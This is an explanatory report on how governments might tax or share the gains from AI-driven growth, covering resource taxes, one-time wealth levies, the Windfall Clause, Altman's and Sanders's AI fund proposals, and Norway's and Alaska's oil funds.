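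Governments could try to tax their own companies' investments abroad. After the 2026 midterm elections, President Trump said that American technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details. Such a tax would leave foreign competitors free to build where they liked.

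The more complete solution is for countries to agree on a common minimum tax. They have pressured tax havens before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy.

Rapid growth could make such threats fail. Suppose a haven starts with 1% of the world's capital and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 20%. It would own more capital than all other countries combined in about 21 years. With growth rates of 5% and 2%, that would take nearly 160 years. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could make it easier to monitor agreements and punish countries that break them, but call this hope "tenuous".

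Albrecht adds that owners could still save less under a worldwide tax, so his objection that capital taxes reduce wages would still apply. In an AK economy, there are no wages to cut and the return on capital does not rise when capital becomes scarcer, so the tax would slow growth instead.

Consumption taxes are less vulnerable to capital flight because governments collect them where people shop, regardless of where the factories are. But if a few thousand people did most of the taxed spending, they could avoid the tax by moving abroad.

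### Land and natural resources

A tax on land and minerals would avoid both capital flight and reduced saving, because owners cannot move land abroad and a tax does not reduce the amount of it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend heavy taxes on the income from anything in fixed supply, including radio frequencies, satellite orbits and possibly datasets that nobody can reproduce. Governments have so far gained little from distinguishing this income from other capital income, but they would gain more as capital's share of income rose.

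Income from fixed resources is difficult to separate from income from ordinary capital in practice. Farmers sell land together with its irrigation, and a heavy tax on the combined value would discourage them from irrigating. The supply of known mineral deposits isn't completely fixed either, because companies find more by exploring. If the government cannot tell the two kinds of income apart, Korinek and Lockwood's model supports a higher tax on both than it would on ordinary capital alone, provided that consumption taxes are capped.

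The larger limitation is that the tax cannot exceed what resources earn. If an acre brings in $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income. Relative to output, taking all of that would raise only a fifth as much as American taxes do now. Counting urban land would increase the figure, but much of that land is valuable because people and businesses gather there, and it would lose value if businesses could easily leave.

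That 5% could still pay for a great deal in a much larger economy. That share could also grow. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, the share of land and minerals rose from 5% to 84% when everything else multiplied a hundredfold. A resource tax might therefore raise little in the early years of explosive growth and become the most important tax as growth approached physical limits.

A new land tax would hurt existing owners at once. If land that earns $5,000 a year sells for $100,000, a permanent tax of half that income will reduce its price to about $50,000. The lower price compensates later buyers for the tax, so the current owner bears the whole cost, as with a one-time tax on wealth.

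### The promise problem

A one-time tax on wealth looks ideal once the wealth exists, and Hemel uses two well-known results to explain why. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under standard assumptions, a government setting taxes before anyone has saved should not tax capital at all. In 1980 Stanley Fischer considered a government that can choose again after people have saved. A tax at that point can't discourage saving that has already happened, so in Hemel's version of the argument, the government should take all the capital and divide it equally.

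If savers expect the government to take all their wealth later, they will save nothing, even if it sincerely promises not to. The best policy would be to take a large share of wealth once and never again, but few governments could convince people that they would not repeat it.

Japan managed a one-off levy in 1946 and 1947, under the same American occupation that oversaw its land reform. It taxed the largest fortunes at up to 90%, and an economic boom followed. People probably believed the levy would not be repeated, because the country had just lost a war and foreign troops would eventually leave. Governments would be increasingly tempted to repeat a levy imposed at the arrival of full automation if capital kept growing quickly, even if that moment seemed just as exceptional. If capital grew by 30% a year, a second levy ten years later could raise almost 14 times as much as the first.

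A recent American proposal shows how easily a one-time tax can become a lasting one. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, described Senator Sanders's plan for AI companies as a one-time 50% tax payable in shares. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the bill would also tax shares that companies issue later, to keep the government's stake at 50%. If a company sold new shares to build a $10 billion data centre, private investors would provide the full $10 billion but own only half of the data centre.

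Most rich countries have imposed a large one-time levy without frightening investors, by introducing a VAT. Hemel gives the example of Elon Musk, whose $200 billion would buy only $160 billion worth of goods after a 20% VAT. (This assumes the tax is 20% of the final price. If it added 20% to prices, he could buy about $167 billion worth.) Hemel suggests that people see a VAT as an ordinary source of revenue. It also doesn't require officials to find and value everyone's assets, so it doesn't make a later seizure of wealth much easier.

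Korinek and Lockwood's main recommendation, a consumption tax, depends on a similar promise, because it avoids distorting saving only if people expect the rate to stay constant. A government that was losing wage tax revenue would probably raise the rate over time. If people expected it to rise from 25% to 50% over ten years, they would lose about 1.8% of their purchasing power for each year they waited to spend, much as they would under a yearly wealth tax of 1.8%. This loss would matter less if returns were 30% than if they were 5%, but the tax would still distort saving.

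Promising never to tax capital may not reassure its owners. Hemel argues that if low taxes allow inequality to keep growing, owners may come to expect the government to seize much more of their wealth later, which discourages saving now. Suppose they see a 5% chance each year of losing everything. If a 2% wealth tax reduced that chance to 2%, their expected yearly loss, including the tax, would fall from 5% to about 4%, and they would have more reason to invest. Hemel calls his argument speculative because nobody knows how much inequality voters will tolerate before they demand a seizure.

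## Public funds, dividends and other plans to share AI wealth

If a state owned part of the AI industry before profits soared, it would depend less on its ability to tax the owners later. Several plans to share AI wealth start from this idea, while others rely on company promises, taxes or gifts of computing power. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, a model promise for AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested three schemes since 2021. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed new taxes on AI companies, and President Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the industry. None of these plans had paid a dividend by the end of November 2026.

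| Plan | Who pays, and in what form | Trigger | Who controls the assets | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | AI companies that sign, in cash | Profits above a set share of gross world product | A foundation or trust, still to be chosen | People worldwide |
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Large companies in shares, landowners in cash | A company's size, or owning land | A national fund | Adult citizens |
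| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Payer unspecified; computing time | None | Each recipient | Everyone |
| AI sovereign wealth fund (Sanders, 2026) | AI companies, in new shares | AI revenue above $200 million a year | A seven-member commission | Americans, as Congress decides |
| Donated stakes (OpenAI, 2026) | Leading AI companies, in shares | Agreement with the government | A public fund, design still open | American citizens |
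| Federal share deals (Trump, since 2025) | Taxpayers, through purchases, grants and loans | A deal with each company | The administration | The Treasury |
| AI jobs tax (Casar, 2026) | AI companies, in cash | AI sales; the rate rises with unemployment | The government | People in publicly funded jobs |

Casar's tax would fall on tokens or revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that it would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and the care of children and the elderly. Its trigger has a weakness, because official unemployment counts only people looking for work. If displaced workers gave up looking, both the unemployment rate and the tax rate could fall.

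### The Windfall Clause

A company that signs the Windfall Clause promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. In an illustrative schedule from O'Keefe and colleagues, the company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

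With GWP at roughly $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion a year, which a few technology companies already earn. The second is $1.2 trillion, which no company has come near. A company with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person in the world.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might accept this because its expected cost is low. A company that saw a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion a year would give up only about $1.7 billion a year on average, and could gain goodwill from governments and employees. The promise would be a contract that a court could enforce.

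The clause protects the public if one company earns vast profits, but barely protects it if capital in general replaces labour. If AI profits came to 80% of GWP and a single company earned them all, it would owe 37% of GWP. If 200 companies split the same profits equally, each would earn 0.4% of GWP, and together they would owe 0.6% of GWP.

No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause, though OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26%. The non-profit gained a definite stake but lost its claim to nearly everything above the cap, which would have been worth far more if growth became explosive.

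### Altman's levy and his gift of computing

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares. Altman estimated that if company values doubled in ten years, each of 250 million adults could receive about $13,500 a year. He also wanted any sale of future payments to be legally unenforceable, so that poor people could not give them up for quick cash.

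The levy takes a fraction of the shares, so it has the same effect on ownership however fast the economy grows. The original owners would hold 60% of their companies after 20 years and half after about 27. With 30% annual growth, that half would be worth over 600 times their original holding. Altman has not turned the plan into legislation.

In a 2024 podcast, Altman wondered whether people might instead receive a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. This idea, called universal basic compute, fits Restrepo's model of full automation, in which a worker earns the value of the computing power that could replace her. Giving her that much computing power would therefore provide the same income as a job. A fixed amount could lose most of its value as chips became cheaper, but a fixed share of all computing power would grow with the industry. He did not propose a way to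 pay for it, and no government has adopted it.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's plan is much more detailed. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, large AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts as large if its training used at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training became more efficient. The tax would reach chipmakers and robot makers as well as companies like OpenAI. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

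Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, and each share would lose half its value. The tax would apply to every class of shares, so the Treasury would also get half of any special voting shares that let a founder control the company. Whenever a company later issued new shares, such as to pay employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number.

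Seven commissioners would manage the fund for five-year terms. The President would choose them from lists provided by congressional leaders, with at most four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits.

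In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% yearly dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. But his bill only authorises Congress to spend that 5%, so Congress would still have to approve the money and could use it for health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

BillTrack50's legislation-tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on 18 June, and no further progress had been reported by the end of November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the midterm elections, but Trump can still veto its bills.

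### Company offers and federal stakes

OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes talks with the White House about donating 1% to 5% of the company. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well.

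Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the company was staying out of the plan to donate shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call reports that he suggested an investment account for everyone, or a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" through federal cheques. None of these suggestions had become a binding commitment by the end of November.

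Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give "pieces" to the American public.

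His administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, for which the government provided up to $8.9 billion. On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about the legal problems. Shortly afterwards he said it was "probably not too late" to get one, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, which reported no decision. The administration has no scheme for passing the gains from its existing stakes to households.

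### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

If Sanders's fund were worth $7 trillion and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of the roughly 342 million US residents. The table shows how the payment changes with the fund's value. In the growth rows, the fund grows by 30% a year after making its payments.

| Case | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per resident at 4% | At 5% |
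|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $820 | $1,020 |
| AI share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $410 | $510 |
| Ten years of 30% growth | $97 trillion | $11,300 | $14,100 |
| Prices halve, then ten years of 30% growth | $48 trillion | $5,600 | $7,100 |
| Twenty years of 30% growth | $1,330 trillion | $156,000 | $194,000 |

The first payment would be small compared with what workers might lose. Prospect, a British magazine, notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so $280 billion would replace little more than 2% of their pay. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every resident would cost $4.1 trillion a year, which would require a fund of about $103 trillion at a 4% annual payout. At 30% annual growth, Sanders's fund would reach that size in just over ten years.

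Growth would make the payments larger without making the country more equal. The $280 billion is about 0.9% of American GDP. If the fund and GDP both grew by 30% a year, each resident would receive $156,000 after 20 years, but the payments would still total about 0.9% of GDP. The public's share of total income would rise only if AI companies grew faster than the rest of the economy.

Raising the cash could also be difficult. Roll Call reports that Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends and admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If they paid out 0.5% of their market value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per resident. Payments could stay low during explosive growth, because a company growing by 30% a year would want to reinvest most of what it earned. The fund could not sell shares, according to Roll Call. Even if it could,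 selling 4% of its holdings each year would reduce the public's stake from 50% to 33% after ten years.

Altman's 5% would be a tenth as large. If each company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, a 4% payout would come to $82 per resident.

### Why the timing matters

Nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be, but a shareholder does not need to predict them, because she receives a fixed fraction of whatever the company earns. A government that instead promised everyone $1,000 a year might promise too much if the gains were smaller than expected, or almost nothing relative to the economy if output grew a hundredfold.

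Public shares would also pay the most in the future where people needed the money most. A 50% stake in the companies in Sanders's estimate is worth about $20,500 per resident. If AI progress stalls, that stake might pay each resident $820 a year or less, but people will still have their wages. If machines take over most work and the shares rise 50-fold, which takes 15 years at 30% annual growth, the same stake will be worth about $1 million per resident and pay $41,000 a year, while a 5% stake would pay $4,100 a year.

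Revenue from a tax on profits would also rise with the gains, but a future government would have to impose and collect the tax. If the public already owned the shares, it would receive the income unless politicians acted to take it away. This advantage would last only while courts enforced the state's ownership.

The early stake produces a windfall only if the government gets it free or below the market price. A government that buys shares at market prices pays for the growth investors already expect, and the United States would have to borrow the money because it runs a deficit. Borrowing $7 trillion at 4% interest would cost $280 billion a year, as much as the fund would pay out. Buying at market prices would still protect the public if growth turned out far faster than investors expected.

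Shares in AI companies would be poor insurance if most of the gains went elsewhere, for example to customers because of competition or to landowners because land is scarce. Sanders's bill would add new companies once they passed the revenue threshold, which would help if start-ups outgrew existing firms. The bill's definition of covered companies isn't limited to American ones, but the US government would struggle to make a Chinese company issue half its shares to it. Altman's 2021 plan spreads the risk better because it includes land and every kind of large company.

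### Incentives and control

The $200 million threshold penalizes growth. Suppose a start-up with $199 million of AI revenue is worth $2 billion. If it made another $2 million in sales, its owners would lose half the company, so they would be better off turning customers away. Founders who expected to cross the threshold would expect to keep only half of their company, and some would start their companies abroad. Sanders's bill would still treat an American company that moved its headquarters abroad as American if its management stayed or its former shareholders still owned most of it, but that rule would not cover companies founded abroad. The Windfall Clause avoids this penalty by taking a larger share only of profits above each threshold.

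The tax could have only a modest effect on founders who are already certain of becoming very rich. Someone who would own $10 billion of shares without the tax still has a strong reason to work for $5 billion. Taxing later share issues is a more serious problem, because it would discourage outside investors from paying for new data centres. That would reduce growth most in an economy where growth depends on investment.

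The state would also regulate companies it partly owned. According to Leddy, DeHaven objects that the government could not be a neutral shareholder because it already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Prospect suggests this conflict of interest may be part of the attraction for Altman, since a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would lose money by regulating AI companies strictly.

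Sanders wants the opposite, a public owner that can refuse dangerous projects. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, from a network of legal scholars, defends the board seats as a way for the public to help decide what the largest companies do. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that government directors would slow innovation. Either could be right, depending on whom future presidents appointed. A commission that blocked an unsafe system would also reduce the dividend, and voters who depended on that income might object.

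Giving one body half the votes in every major AI company could make it easier to abuse power. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies' conduct, but a government that ignored the law would already control half of every board. Non-voting shares would remove this danger and provide the same income, but the public would lose its say in how the companies are run.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) adds that governments have misused such funds elsewhere. Russia, for example, has spent much of its National Wealth Fund on the war in Ukraine. The magazine considers misuse on that scale unlikely in America but thinks so much money would still tempt officials.

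### Risk, the constitution and everyone else

A fund that owned only AI companies would share all their risks. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's Intel stake rose to $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Many AI companies also invest in one another and buy one another's products, so their shares could fall together. Sanders's fund would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in its value, although his office claims that the companies would bear any losses. The government would not lose money it had invested, because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

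Courts might also strike down a compulsory transfer of shares. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for requiring them to hand over part of their crop. AI shareholders could argue that their shares deserve the same protection. If they won and the government had to pay full price, Sanders's fund would cost $7 trillion. His supporters could answer that Congress has broad power to tax and that the government doesn't owe compensation for an ordinary tax.

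Calling the levy a tax raises another problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, apart from income taxes, among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the population would have to pay a tenth of the tax even if it had no AI companies. Sanders describes the levy as an excise on AI activity, which needs no such division, but a court could decide that it is a direct tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how far Congress may tax wealth or gains that owners have not yet turned into cash. Donated shares and ordinary purchases avoid both problems.

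The American funds would all exclude most of humanity. This fits badly with Sanders's argument that AI belongs to the public because developers built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Writers and programmers in India or Nigeria contributed to that knowledge too. Dividing the $280 billion equally among 8.3 billion people would give each about $34 a year. That would matter to the poorest, but each American would get over $780 less than if only Americans shared the money. The Windfall Clause is the only detailed plan here that aims to benefit people everywhere, and it depends on companies volunteering.

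Other countries could buy shares in AI companies on the stock market. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns large stakes in American technology companies. Poor countries have much less to invest, and if they bought shares after prices had risen, they would get only a small part of the gains.

### What Norway and Alaska did with oil

Norway founded its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns part of many fields directly. The companies kept investing, partly because they could deduct their costs and the state shared their losses. This is evidence that a government can take most of an industry's rent without destroying the industry, if it leaves investors a normal return.

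Norway's fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and may not own more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares. This limits both the state's control over business and the damage from any single bankruptcy. Even so, the fund lost 23% on its investments in the 2008 financial crisis. Under a budget guideline, the government spends about 3% of the fund each year, roughly $11,700 per citizen, on public services rather than sending citizens cheques.

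Alaska puts at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into its Permanent Fund and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. To qualify, they must have lived in the state for a full year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill.

The dividend varies because politicians decide how much of the money to spend on other things. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the state owed residents no dividend unless the legislature approved the money. The state now draws about 5% of the fund each year, more than $5,000 per resident, but only about a fifth of that went to dividends in 2025. Congress could cut payments from Sanders's fund in the same way, because it would also have to approve each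 one.

Both places began with oil that the state already owned or controlled. DeHaven considers this the main difference from Sanders's plan, which would take shares from private owners. LPE Project replies that the public has a claim on AI companies because their models would be worthless without the public's data. Even if one accepts this argument, it doesn't establish whether the public's fair share is 5% or 50%.

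### Cash payments and work

Alaska also offers evidence on whether people stop working when they receive a regular payment. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. Using data up to 2014, they found no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less but spent their dividends locally, which created work for others.

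Alaska's dividend is too small to live on. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, tested a larger payment from 2020 to 2023. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The $1,000 payments raised the average recipient household's income by about 40%.

Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the workforce by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, or roughly 13 cents lower for each extra dollar they received. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

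These effects are moderate, but they would add to the cost of a national programme, because the government would lose some income tax if earnings fell by 13 cents per dollar paid. The trial could not measure what would happen if everyone received the money. Landlords might raise rents, or extra spending might create jobs, as it seems to have done in Alaska.

Governments could also give people capital, such as shares, instead of a regular income. The United States already does this on a small scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. By the child's eighteenth birthday, that money would grow to about $3,400 at a 7% annual return, or about $112,000 at 30%. Older people receive nothing from the scheme, although many would lose their wages too.

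A trial in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly gives some support to large one-off grants. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that villagers who received about $500 at once started more businesses and earned more than those who received a similar amount spread over two years. Total work did not fall in either group. Capital helped because recipients could combine it with their own labour, which full automation would make less valuable. Capital grants would then help mainly through investment returns, and anyone who sold their shares early would have no wages to rebuild their savings.

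### If the economy no longer needs workers

The trials mostly tested whether cash discourages work. In a fully automated economy this would hardly matter, since machines could do whatever people stopped doing. A basic income could then be as large as capital owners or voters would allow. Any loss of output would come from weaker investment, which none of these trials measured.

Almost all the recipients could also earn wages, and those in OpenResearch's trial knew the payments would end after three years. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how people would fare if they lived on a dividend for decades with no prospect of paid work. They might flourish, as many retired people do, or they might miss the purpose and company that jobs provide.

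The politics of dividends could also change. Alaska's politicians cut the dividend when the budget was short, even though Alaskans vote, work and run the state's services. People who depended on an AI fund for nearly all their income would resist cuts fiercely at elections, but they would lack the leverage Alaskans have outside elections as workers and taxpayers.

Owning shares might not give them much control either if AI systems managed the companies. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents its author's own views, argues that competition would push human managers and owners to stop intervening, because each intervention would slow the business down. A public fund could still collect dividends from such companies as long as the law was upheld, but its directors would struggle to use their half of the votes.
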